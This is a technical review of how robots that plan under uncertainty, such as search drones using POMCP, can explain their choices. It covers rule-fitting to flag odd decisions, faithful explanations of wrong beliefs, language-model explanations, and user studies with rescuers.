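A drone flies over area A twice, finds nobody and leaves. It tells the operator, "I left because there is only a 1% chance that the hiker is in A." This could mislead the operator in two ways. The stated reason may be false, because the drone may have left only because its planner drew an unlucky set of simulations. Or the planner may have used the 1% figure, but the figure is too low because the camera misses many more people than the drone assumes, and the hiker may well be in A.

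A faithful explanation reports what determined the robot's choice, but the beliefs behind that choice can still be false. Operators therefore need separate checks for whether the explanation is faithful and whether the robot's beliefs are true.

### When a choice is an accident of sampling

Planners such as POMCP choose actions by averaging the results of a limited number of simulated futures. In *Explaining the influence of prior knowledge on POMCP policies*, Castellini, Marchesini and colleagues gave the planner between 256 and 32,768 simulations per decision and found that it tended to do better with more.

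The robot in the corridor shows why the number matters. It needs 13 minutes on average if it listens first and 14 if it goes straight to room 1. But a single simulated search takes either 11 or 21 minutes with listening, and either 10 or 20 without. If the planner simulates each option 25 times, the worse option comes out ahead about one time in five. With 100 simulations of each, this happens about one time in twenty, and with 1,000 almost never. (POMCP doesn't divide its simulations evenly, so these figures are only a guide.)

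Suppose the robot draws an unlucky sample and goes straight to room 1. The explanation "Going straight was faster on average" would be faithful, because it matches the planner's averages, but another sample would probably have reversed them. "I went straight because she is probably in room 1" quotes the belief correctly and sounds more sensible. Yet the same belief normally leads this robot to listen, so it can't be the whole reason. It would be more useful for the operator to know that the two options were close and that the planner had run too few simulations to tell which was better. One easy way to check this is to rerun the planner from the same belief with new random draws and see whether it makes the same choice.

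### Fitting a rule to the planner's record

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, look for a pattern across many decisions instead of explaining one at a time. They point out that POMCP may not have the information to answer "why not the other action?" when someone asks. Their method, XPOMCP, uses a recording of the robot's belief and action at every step:

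1. An expert writes a rule with blanks in it. For a search drone, this might be "leave an area when the probability that the person is there is below __".
2. A solver fills in the blanks so that the rule fits as many of the recorded decisions as possible.
3. The program lists the decisions that break the completed rule.
4. It measures how far the belief behind each of these decisions is from the beliefs the rule would accept, and flags the decision if the distance exceeds a threshold.

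In step 2, each decision gives the solver a condition. If the robot took the action in the rule, its belief should satisfy the rule, and if it did something else, its belief shouldn't. The solver can ignore a condition at a cost of one point, and it looks for the numbers with the lowest total cost. For step 4, Mazzi and his co-authors use the Hellinger distance between two beliefs *P* and *Q*:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

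This is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that have no possible state in common.

They tried the method on a simulated robot that follows a path of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and the robot has only noisy readings of which. Going faster earns more points but makes collisions more likely. Mazzi and colleagues deliberately gave one of the planner's settings a wrong value and recorded 3,500 decisions. The expert's template required at least 90% confidence in a clear segment for the first condition below. The solver produced this rule for going at top speed:

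- the probability of a clear segment is at least 0.910; or
- the probability of a heavily obstructed segment is at most 0.013; or
- the probability of a clear segment is at least 0.838 and the probability of a lightly obstructed one is at least 0.132.

Only 33 decisions broke the rule. With a distance threshold of 0.1, the program flagged four of them. In each case below, the robot went at top speed when the rule prohibited it.

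| Clear | Lightly obstructed | Heavily obstructed | Distance from the rule | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.353 | yes |
| 0.261 | 0.461 | 0.278 | 0.309 | yes |
| 0.671 | 0.198 | 0.131 | 0.172 | yes |
| 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.094 | 0.139 | yes |
| 0.775 | 0.196 | 0.029 | 0.041 | no |
| 0.826 | 0.160 | 0.014 | 0.011 | no |

In the first row, the robot was almost completely uncertain about what was ahead but still went at top speed. In the last row, it missed the second condition by only 0.001, and a gap that small reflects the rule's threshold more than the robot's behavior.

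A rule like this is easy to read, but it isn't the reason for any particular decision, because the planner never uses it. The rule also depends only on the current segment, while the planner accounts for the rest of the path and the time elapsed. A flagged decision may therefore have a good reason that the template leaves out. The rule can also be odd in situations the recording doesn't cover. For example, its second condition, taken literally, lets the robot go at top speed when it is certain that the segment is lightly obstructed.

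### How well does it find real mistakes?

Nobody can compute the best policy for the path problem, so Mazzi and colleagues checked the flagged decisions by hand. For a proper test they used Tiger, a standard problem that resembles the search of two rooms. One door hides a treasure and the other a tiger. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points and opening the tiger door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time.

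Starting from even odds, one reading raises the probability that a door is the better one to 0.85, and a second reading that agrees raises it to 0.97. Opening that door loses 6.5 points on average at 0.85 but gains 6.7 at 0.97, so the planner should wait until the probability reaches 0.97. An exact solver confirms which decisions are right.

The researchers again introduced errors by lowering the planner's setting for how widely rewards can vary. When this setting is too low, the planner settles on an action too early and stops trying the others. They compared XPOMCP with *isolation forest*, a standard program that looks for unusual data without needing a rule from an expert. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged decisions that were wrong with the share of wrong decisions that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1.

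| Planner setting (110 is correct) | Wrong decisions | F1 score, XPOMCP | F1 score, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 23.7% | 0.980 | 0.437 |

In one recording with the worst setting, XPOMCP flagged 637 of 2,659 decisions, all correctly, including the planner's decision to open a door at a probability of 0.5.

The expert had supplied much of the answer behind these impressive scores. Under the template, the planner should open a door only when its belief is above 0.9, and the beliefs in this problem cluster around 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. Any cut-off between 0.86 and 0.96 would have separated good openings from bad ones, so there was little left for the solver to find. A rescue expert may not know the right cut-off so well. The study also had no users, so it can't show whether an operator would understand the rules or act on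 the flags.

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), a second paper, used the rules to block such decisions before the robot carried them out. This version was also run with the correct setting, so it gives some evidence about accidents of sampling. In the path problem, the rule changed 7 of 3,500 decisions and raised the average score per run from 24.7 to 26.0. Mazzi and colleagues attribute the blocked decisions to simulations that estimated the risk of top speed poorly, even though the planner used 32,768 particles. That is plausible, but the total gain over 100 runs was about 133 points, and a single collision loses 100. One or two avoided collisions could account for most of the gain.

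Newer methods require less work from the expert. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits a POMDP planner's recorded decisions, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) does something similar for agents that see the full state. The expert still has to choose the vocabulary from which the program builds its rules, so no rule can refer to remaining battery life unless the expert included a term for it.

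### A faithful report of a wrong belief

None of these checks would catch a drone with a bad camera. Suppose the drone starts with a 0.5 probability that the hiker is in area A and assumes that its camera misses 10% of the people it flies over. In fact, it misses 50%, perhaps because the designers measured its performance over open fields. There are no false alarms. After one empty pass, the drone's belief falls to

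$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} = 0.091$$

With the true miss rate, it should fall only to 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333. The next table continues the calculation. Its last column is for a camera that misses half of people because dense trees cover half of the places where the hiker might be. This camera always sees someone in the open and never sees someone under the trees.

| Empty passes | Drone's belief that she is in A | Correct, if each pass misses 50% independently | Correct, if half the places are hidden |
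|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

After two passes, the drone is 99% confident that A is empty, but the correct probability that she is there is still at least one in five. If the misses are independent, it would take seven empty passes to bring that probability down to 1%. The error also grows with each empty pass, because the drone divides its odds for A by ten when it should only halve them.

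In the last column, passes after the first change nothing, because a person hidden by dense trees on the first pass stays hidden on later ones. If a drone's calculation accounted for its camera missing half of all people but treated each pass as independent, it would report 11.1% after three passes instead of the correct 33.3%.

In all these cases, "I left because there is only a 1% chance that she is in A" would be a faithful explanation. Running the planner again would give the same answer, and a rule fitted to its decisions would also select leaving. Two empty passes in a row have a probability of 0.505 under the drone's model and 0.625 under the correct one with independent misses, so they are only weak evidence of which model is right. In Wang, Pynadath and Hill's experiment, the robot's confidence fell when its microphone contradicted its broken camera, but this drone has only the camera.

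A field trial is much more informative. If a crew laid out ten dummies, a drone with a true miss rate of 10% would miss five or more only about once in 600 trials. The dummies would have to lie where lost people do, including under trees. An explanation could also state the assumption, for example, "There is a 1% chance that she is in A, if the camera misses only one person in ten." A pilot who has just watched the thermal image turn to noise would have good reason to dispute that assumption.

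In simulation, researchers know the true state, so they can measure the error in the planner's belief. Castellini and colleagues calculate it as the distance between the belief and the truth. They correctly told the planner that two segments of a path had a 0.9 probability of being equally difficult, and found that better performance went along with beliefs closer to the truth. Before a mission, a team could use the same measure to see how much damage incorrect information does. The team could not use it during a search, because nobody knows where the hiker is.

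### Can a robot judge its own competence?

A robot can also report how well it expects to perform a task. This differs from confidence in a location, since a drone may be very uncertain about the hiker's location and still be likely to find her within an hour. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, call such an estimate *machine self-confidence*. They split it into several factors to help a supervisor judge whether the robot's software suits the task.

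*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes a robot that simulates its task 100 times with its own policy before setting off, then summarizes the results in a short statement. It compares how far the good results lie above zero with how far the bad ones lie below. In the simplest form of this calculation, if 80 simulations earn 10 points each and 20 lose 15 points each, the good side averages 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the bad side 0.2 × 15 = 3, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. The program places this ratio on a scale from −1 to 1 and chooses one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The user might read, "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

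*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises experiments in which people supervised a robot in a simulated delivery task, with or without reports of its self-confidence. The reports raised trust slightly. The paper interprets the small effect as a sign that people adjusted their expectations to what the robot could do, instead of trusting it more just because it gave reports. But the effect could also be small because the reports did very little. Comparing genuine reports with randomly generated ones would help separate these explanations, and another study cited in the paper made that comparison.

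An assessment by simulation helps most when the robot's model is right and the task is hard. It can't expose a wrong model, because the simulations use the same model. Suppose someone is definitely in the area, the drone plans two passes, and misses are independent. In simulations with a 10% miss rate, the drone finds the person 99% of the time. With the true miss rate of 50%, it would succeed 75% of the time. The wrong miss rate that made the drone overestimate how thoroughly it had searched would also make it overestimate its competence.

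### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a robot's records into fluent answers to questions nobody planned for, but that fluency makes false reasons harder to notice. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested such explanations with a simulated medic and engineer who rescue victims from a building where rubble may hide people. A program fits a decision tree that imitates an agent's recorded behaviour, then gives the language model the branch that leads to the agent's current action. The language model then writes the explanation.

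The agents followed hand-written policies, so the researchers knew each one's strategy. Some cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. At certain moments, both strategies led to the same move. At these moments, GPT-4 failed to identify an exploring agent's strategy in all 20 attempts when it had no decision tree. Giving it examples of the agent's past behaviour didn't help. It described the agent as clearing rubble, which is what one might expect a rescuer to do. When it was given the relevant branch of the tree, it was right 90% of the time.

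Twenty-nine participants then tried to predict an agent's next move. They did significantly better with explanations based on the tree than with no explanation, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. However, the statements they marked as false did not significantly match the ones that were false. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out some ability, but it gives no reason to rely on operators to catch them. In interviews, some participants said they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy because those explanations could have fitted another agent's.

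In this case, the text was checked against the agents' known intentions. But the language model received only states and actions, not beliefs, so its explanations could not show that an agent had entered a room on a 30% chance. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that such an explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the agent's actual decision process.

Giving the language model the planner's own record seems safer. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. The language model receives figures from the search tree, such as how often the planner tried each move and the average result. The agent always knows where it is, so this planner has no belief to report. Of 21 answers, 15 passed all the checks for whether they mentioned the chosen action, the risks and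 the move in question.

An explanation can mention a risk but report it incorrectly. The paper's sample answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. Lu and colleagues discuss the answer's length and a move it omits, but not this contradiction. Their system can also run extra simulations when the saved tree doesn't cover the user's question. These may better identify the best move, but the planner didn't have their results when it chose, so an explanation that cites them as the reason for its choice would be unfaithful.

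*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a POMDP to adapt explanations of task plans to the reader. The hidden state is the reader's attention and understanding, not what a robot is searching for. The program uses its belief about the reader to choose the tone, structure and level of detail. A study of the resulting texts had 32 participants. An explanation could misstate the plan even if it suits the reader perfectly.

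None of these three papers checks a written explanation against the belief of a robot that plans with probabilities. Part of that check would be easy to automate. A program could insert the probabilities from the stored belief and leave only the wording to the language model, which would prevent contradictions like the one on the frozen lake. Reasons are harder to check. A tester could change the stored belief so that the planner would choose differently, ask for a new explanation, and see whether the stated reason changes too.

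### Does it help if the language model plans from an explicit belief?

In *Belief-State Engine*, the language model chooses the actions itself. A separate program calculates the exact belief with Bayes' rule and shows it to the model in place of the history of actions and readings. The operator can inspect the same numbers at every step.

In the Tiger problem, GPT-4o found the treasure in 38 of 40 attempts with this belief. It succeeded in 32 of 40 with no belief, and in the same number when it kept its own written summary of what it believed. In both of those versions, it opened a door after a single 85% reading. In a larger task about attacking a computer network, the methods didn't differ clearly in the rewards they earned. The paper's abstract also describes more evidence than its results contain. It lists six methods for comparison, ten tests of individual design choices and a repeat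 with an open-weights model. The study ran only three of those methods, including the new one, and three of the design tests, and it didn't run the repeat.

An operator would know exactly which belief the language model had received, but not why it chose a particular action based on that belief. The study didn't evaluate any explanations. The researchers planned to test how the agent performs with a wrong starting belief, but this was one of the tests they left for later.

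## How close have the tests come to a real rescue?

The table below lists the main studies of explanations and displays from the earlier sections, plus a master's thesis from Delft, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022). "Partly" marks planners that used the current probabilities but did not plan for how later readings would change them.

| Study | Setting | Participants | Real robot? | Planned over a belief? | Measures |
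|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) | Online reconnaissance game | 202 online workers | No | Yes | Trust, felt understanding, compliance, correct decisions, mission success |
| Wang and colleagues (2018) | Similar game | 61 students at a military school | No | Yes | Trust, felt understanding, compliance, correct decisions, naming the faulty part |
| Tabrez and colleagues | Mine hunt with a headset | 19 people | No | Partly | Trust, stress, compliance, time |
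| Luebbers and colleagues | Treasure hunt with drones | 10 students, then 91 online workers | No | Partly | Usefulness, trust, compliance, treasures found |
| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | Videos of search drones | 78 online, 7 with drone experience | No | No | Details understood, workload |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | Maps of a mock disaster site | 22, then 27 | No | No | Explanations chosen, judgements of plans |
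| Soni and colleagues | Evacuation of a victim | 40 people | No | No | Time, puzzling steps, quiz score |
| Kap | Disaster-site game | 46 students and recent graduates | No | Unclear | Trust, felt understanding, situation awareness, survivors saved |
| Zhang | Disaster-site game | 34 people | No | No | Situation awareness, felt control |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Rescue in a building | 29 people | No | No | Predicting the next move, spotting false statements |
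| Wang (2023) | Planning a wilderness search | 25 students | No robot | No planner | Felt understanding, trust, workload, time |
| Qu and colleagues | Mock search with a robot dog | 30 people | Yes | No probabilities shown | Situation awareness |
| Kraske and colleagues | Grid search | None | No | Yes | Average score for each goal |
| Mazzi and colleagues | Path problem and Tiger | None | No | Yes | Wrong decisions flagged |
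| Chitnis and colleagues | Grid with objects to recover | None | No | Yes | Value and number of messages |
| Renoux and colleagues | Patrol past an alarm | None | No | Yes | Messages, agreement with the operator |

Only the two experiments by Wang, Pynadath and their co-workers gave people explanations from a robot that planned fully over a belief. That robot judged buildings, so it never had to explain why it chose a route or stopped to gather information. Kraske and colleagues' method for explaining routes has not been tested with users. Very few participants in these studies were rescuers.

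### What can each measure show?

A rating of felt understanding measures whether people think they know enough, and they may be wrong, like the students in the 2018 experiment who felt they understood the robot better but were worse at finding its faulty part.

Asking people to predict the robot's next action is a stricter test, but the question must be chosen carefully when the robot reacts to what it senses. For example, the robot in the corridor listens before it chooses between two rooms, and its microphone will indicate room 1 with probability 0.56. If a researcher asks, before the robot listens, which room it will search first, someone who understands the robot perfectly will say "room 1" and be right 56% of the time. Someone who thinks the robot ignores its microphone and goes to the likelier room will give the same answer. "Which room will it search if the microphone indicates room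 2?" is a better question, because only the person who understands the robot will get it right.

Researchers use trust ratings to measure people's attitude to the robot and compliance rates to measure their behaviour. To judge whether that trust or compliance is justified, they have to look separately at how people respond to the robot's good and bad advice, because someone who rejects recommendations at random can comply just as often as someone who rejects only the wrong ones.

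Studies usually measure workload with a questionnaire after the task. A low score could mean the explanation made the job easier, or that the person stopped paying attention to the robot.

Task outcome is the measure closest to what a rescue team cares about, but it depends heavily on luck. If an explanation raised the share of successful searches from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 350 searches with it and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. By comparison, the Boulder Emergency Squad flew drones at only 114 incidents in six years, not all of them searches. Scoring people by how closely they match a computed best plan avoids the problem of luck, but Zhou and colleagues point out that real searches rarely follow a single "optimal" decision.

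### Why do the measures disagree?

An explanation can improve someone's understanding without changing any decision, or lead to a new decision that turns out badly by chance. An operator persuaded to let the robot in the corridor stop and listen would still find, after most missions, that skipping the stop would have been faster, and might trust the robot less even though the explanation led to a better policy.

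Zhang's thesis has a puzzling disagreement of this kind. Participants led a simulated rescue by ranking victims' characteristics, such as age, vital signs and difficulty of rescue, and the robot used that ranking to choose whom to rescue. Half of the 34 participants also saw explanations of which victim the robot would choose and which it would have chosen under a different ranking. A part-time firefighter had helped select this type of explanation and advised that a leader needs explanations more during the task than after it.

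The explanations raised the average situation awareness score from 30 to 41 out of 100. Scores rose most on questions about what would happen next, from 26 to 40. The explanations did not change how much in control people felt (3.12 out of 5 without them and 3.10 with them). Yet people with higher awareness scores tended to feel more in control, with a correlation of 0.50.

The study may have been too small to show an effect on felt control. In Zhang's analysis, scoring ten points higher on the questions about the future was associated with 0.17 extra points of felt control. The explanations raised those scores by about 14 points, so they would be expected to raise felt control by roughly 0.23. With 17 people in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between groups is about ±0.4, enough to hide such a rise.

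The gain in awareness may also be less impressive than it looks. One question about the future was whom the robot would rescue next and why, which is the information the explanation gives. Participants had ten seconds to check the screen before answering, so some may have read the answer there.

Measuring several things at once at least makes such disagreements visible. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) measured performance, reliance, trust, cognitive load and situation awareness in an online experiment with 180 people and six visual explanations.

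### Five rescuers and a simulated search

Ray, Laouar and colleagues (2023) came closest to practice in *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search*. They asked five members of the Boulder Emergency Squad, who were drone pilots or had credentials in search management, how they would direct a drone to look for a missing fisherman in a real open space in Colorado.

The rescuers marked a paper map. They could name priorities, such as trails, and outline areas with instructions like "search north of the bridge". They could also mark places to visit or avoid. A program turned these marks into a reward for every 100-metre cell of the map:

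$$r_g = \theta^{T}\Phi_g + \Delta^{T}\Psi_g$$

Here Φ measures how close cell *g* is to features such as trails, streams and buildings, and Ψ measures how well the cell fits the rescuer's instructions about the outlined areas. The weights θ and Δ set how much each of these matters. Closeness is 1 at the feature, 0.37 at 100 metres and 0.14 at 200 metres. The program adjusts the weights until places marked "visit" tend to score high and places marked "avoid" tend to score low. Marking a few points along one stream "visit" can therefore raise the reward along every stream on the map.

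After the rescuers drew on their maps, the rest of the test was a computer simulation. The map covered about 26 square kilometres, and the fisherman stayed still. The simulation sampled his location from a model informed by the squad's chief. For each rescuer's map, Ray and colleagues ran 100 searches from each of four launch sites. They compared a POMDP planner with a baseline meant to represent current automatic flight modes. The baseline drone flew through the marked points, swept the outlined areas and then swept the whole map.

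| Rescuer | Found by the POMDP drone | Found by the baseline | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.3% | 54.8% | 20.5 |
| 2 | 54.5% | 23.3% | 31.2 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 46.3% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 44.3% | 25.5% | 18.8 |
| 5 | 51.0% | 45.8% | 5.2 |
| Average | 57.6% | 39.1% | 18.5 |

The POMDP drone found the fisherman 47% more often than the baseline did. The "18% more victim finds" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points. The result also depended heavily on which rescuer had marked the map. The same planner succeeded in 44% of searches with one rescuer's input and 75% with another's. Ray and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement for all five rescuers, but for rescuer 5 that seems to rely on treating the baseline's success rate as exact. The gap was 5.2 points, with 400 searches for each method, which is not significant if both rates are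 subject to chance.

According to the abstract, the plans are also 15 times more efficient, measured by the reward collected per time step. But that reward includes points for visiting places the rescuer wanted, which only the POMDP planner was built to collect, so the figure doesn't mean that the drone found people 15 times faster. In the one pair of flights the paper illustrates, the POMDP drone was 2.6 times faster.

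The simulated sensor was much more reliable than a real one. When the drone was within one cell of the fisherman, it reported the correct cell 80% of the time and each of two neighbouring cells 10% of the time, which appears to leave no chance of missing him. Empty ground never caused a false alarm. The same squad's thermal camera had not shown enough detail in mountain cliffs.

Ray and colleagues also checked whether the program's rewards matched each rescuer's own ratings of 21 places. The errors were between 0.009 and 0.025, compared with 2 to 3 for random guesses. However, the formula divides each error by the program's uncertainty about that place, so greater uncertainty lowers the reported error. The random guesses had a fixed uncertainty of 1. This makes it hard to say how much of the gap comes from real agreement.

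The study did not test any explanations. The rescuers did not supervise the simulated flights, so they never had to decide whether to let the drone continue or whether to believe its reports.

### Did the rescuer make a request or give a clue?

Ray and colleagues included the rescuers' preferences in the drone's reward but not in its belief about the fisherman's location. They considered treating the marked map as an estimate of that location, but wanted the belief to stay uncertain until the drone's own observations gave a reason to change it.

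The drone loses 1 point per step and earns 1,000 for reaching the fisherman. It also earns each cell's reward the first time it goes there. Suppose he is equally likely to be in any of the 2,596 cells. Stepping into one of them then earns

$$\frac{1000}{2596} = 0.39$$

points on average for the chance of finding him. If a rescuer's marks make a riverside cell worth 5 points, the drone will fly there mainly for those points. Ray and colleagues set the reward for finding him higher than that of any marked cell, but at the start of a search it is multiplied by a very small probability.

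An honest explanation would therefore be "I am going to the river because you marked it." If the drone instead said "I am searching the river because he is likely to be there," the rescuer might take this as independent support for their own hunch, even though the drone was only acting on that hunch.

The choice also affects what the drone does after a search finds nobody. Suppose a rescuer thinks there is a 90% chance that the fisherman is by the river and a 10% chance that he is on a hill. The drone searches the river, with an 80% chance of finding him if he is there, and finds nobody.

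| How the drone uses the rescuer's view | River before | River after the empty search | Next search |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence in the belief | 90% | 64% | River again |
| As a reward for the first visit | 50% | 17% | Hill |

The second drone leaves the river too early if the rescuer has good reasons for being 90% sure, but it gets to the hill sooner if the rescuer is wrong. A reward suits a request, such as checking a campsite because children are staying there, better than it suits evidence about where the missing person is. The rescuers' marks may have contained both requests and evidence. The rescuers often favoured streams and trail intersections, presumably in part because they expected a fisherman to be near such places.

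### What happens when people can change the belief?

*HARPS* (Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing; Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) took the other approach, having a person tell a drone what they have seen. The drone then updates its belief with Bayes' rule. The person can outline and name a landmark on a map, then use it in a report such as "The target is north of the farm." The planner also chooses questions to ask the person, such as "Is the target inside the trees?"

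The user study had 36 participants, including three active in search and rescue and two professional drone operators. Each had up to 15 minutes per mission to help a simulated drone catch a target that moved by car or on foot. They could look for the target through seven cameras spread around the landscape.

| What the person could do | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the drone searched alone) | 19 of 40 |
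| Answer the drone's questions | 28 of 36 |
| Volunteer reports | 32 of 36 |
| Both | 35 of 36 |

(The paper gives the drone's solo rate as 47.5% in one place and 45.5% in another, but only 47.5% is possible with 40 runs.)

Every form of help was significantly better than none. The difference between 32 and 35 catches is too small to show that adding questions to volunteered reports helped. The results also reflect the seven extra cameras as much as the teamwork, and a commander searching a forest for a hiker rarely has a live view of where the hiker might be.

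Drawing more landmarks did not always help, because each one gave the planner more possible questions to consider. In three of the four missions with the most drawings, the drone failed to catch the target and sometimes repeated its routes. A participant trying to be thorough had no obvious way of knowing that the extra landmarks were slowing the planner down.

HARPS also gives the clearest evidence here that people can find a belief-based planner hard to follow. Several participants were frustrated because the drone seemed to ignore their reports. It sometimes went to cut off the target's escape instead of flying to the place they had mentioned. One wrote, "I still couldn't figure out what the robot was doing sometimes", but admitted that the drone had been quite competent in the end. Burks and colleagues suggest more training. A short message such as "Your report counts; I'm going to the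 junction the target is likely to reach next" might also have helped, but they did not test explanations.

The planner already produced part of what such a message needs. While the drone flew to one junction, the planner worked out what to do next for each of the two readings it might receive. Burks and colleagues did this to save time, and in simulations it raised the capture rate from 76% to 85%. A display could show the operator both possible readings and the next step planned for each.

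The drone kept returning to a town with many roads, so one participant worked around the system's limits by knowingly giving it a false report to draw it elsewhere. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the target being in the town or in the hills, and is programmed to treat people's reports as right 90% of the time. A report that the target is in the hills then lowers the town's probability to 0.1, whether or not the report is true. In the test, the drone later caught the target with the help of an accurate report. In a rescue, the false report would also mislead everyone else who relied on the drone's probabilities.

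The participant wanted to make a request, but the system accepted only evidence. A rescuer using Ray and colleagues' design would have the opposite problem, because they could enter a confirmed sighting only as a preference. Operators need to be able to enter both evidence and preferences, and explanations are easier to keep truthful if the system records which one the operator entered.

### Have rescue teams tried any of this in the field?

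Among the studies described here, the outdoor test in Boulder, which used traffic cones and a real drone, comes closest to a real rescue. It compared ways of instructing the drone but did not test explanations of its choices.

Other recent work also focuses on helping the robot understand the operator. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025), participants used a game controller to drive a small real robot among foam boxes, in a task the paper calls "search-and-rescue" (the quotation marks are the paper's). The experiment tested how well the robot could assist when the participant might be heading for any of six places. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for studying how operators behave when they work with several kinds of robots in search and rescue, and for inferring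 what they intend.

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 on explanations under partial observability found no field trial with rescue teams. The search did not cover reports from European rescue-robot projects, underground robot competitions or recent drone exercises, so such a trial may well exist.

The searches used to test planners are also getting harder. The robot in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) looks for victims in a building it has no map of. Its belief covers its own position, the positions of landmarks, and which landmarks have a victim. With ten landmarks, the last part alone has 1,024 possibilities. Such a robot might turn back to a doorway it has already searched because it has lost track of where it is. An operator who saw only a map of likely victim locations couldn't tell why.
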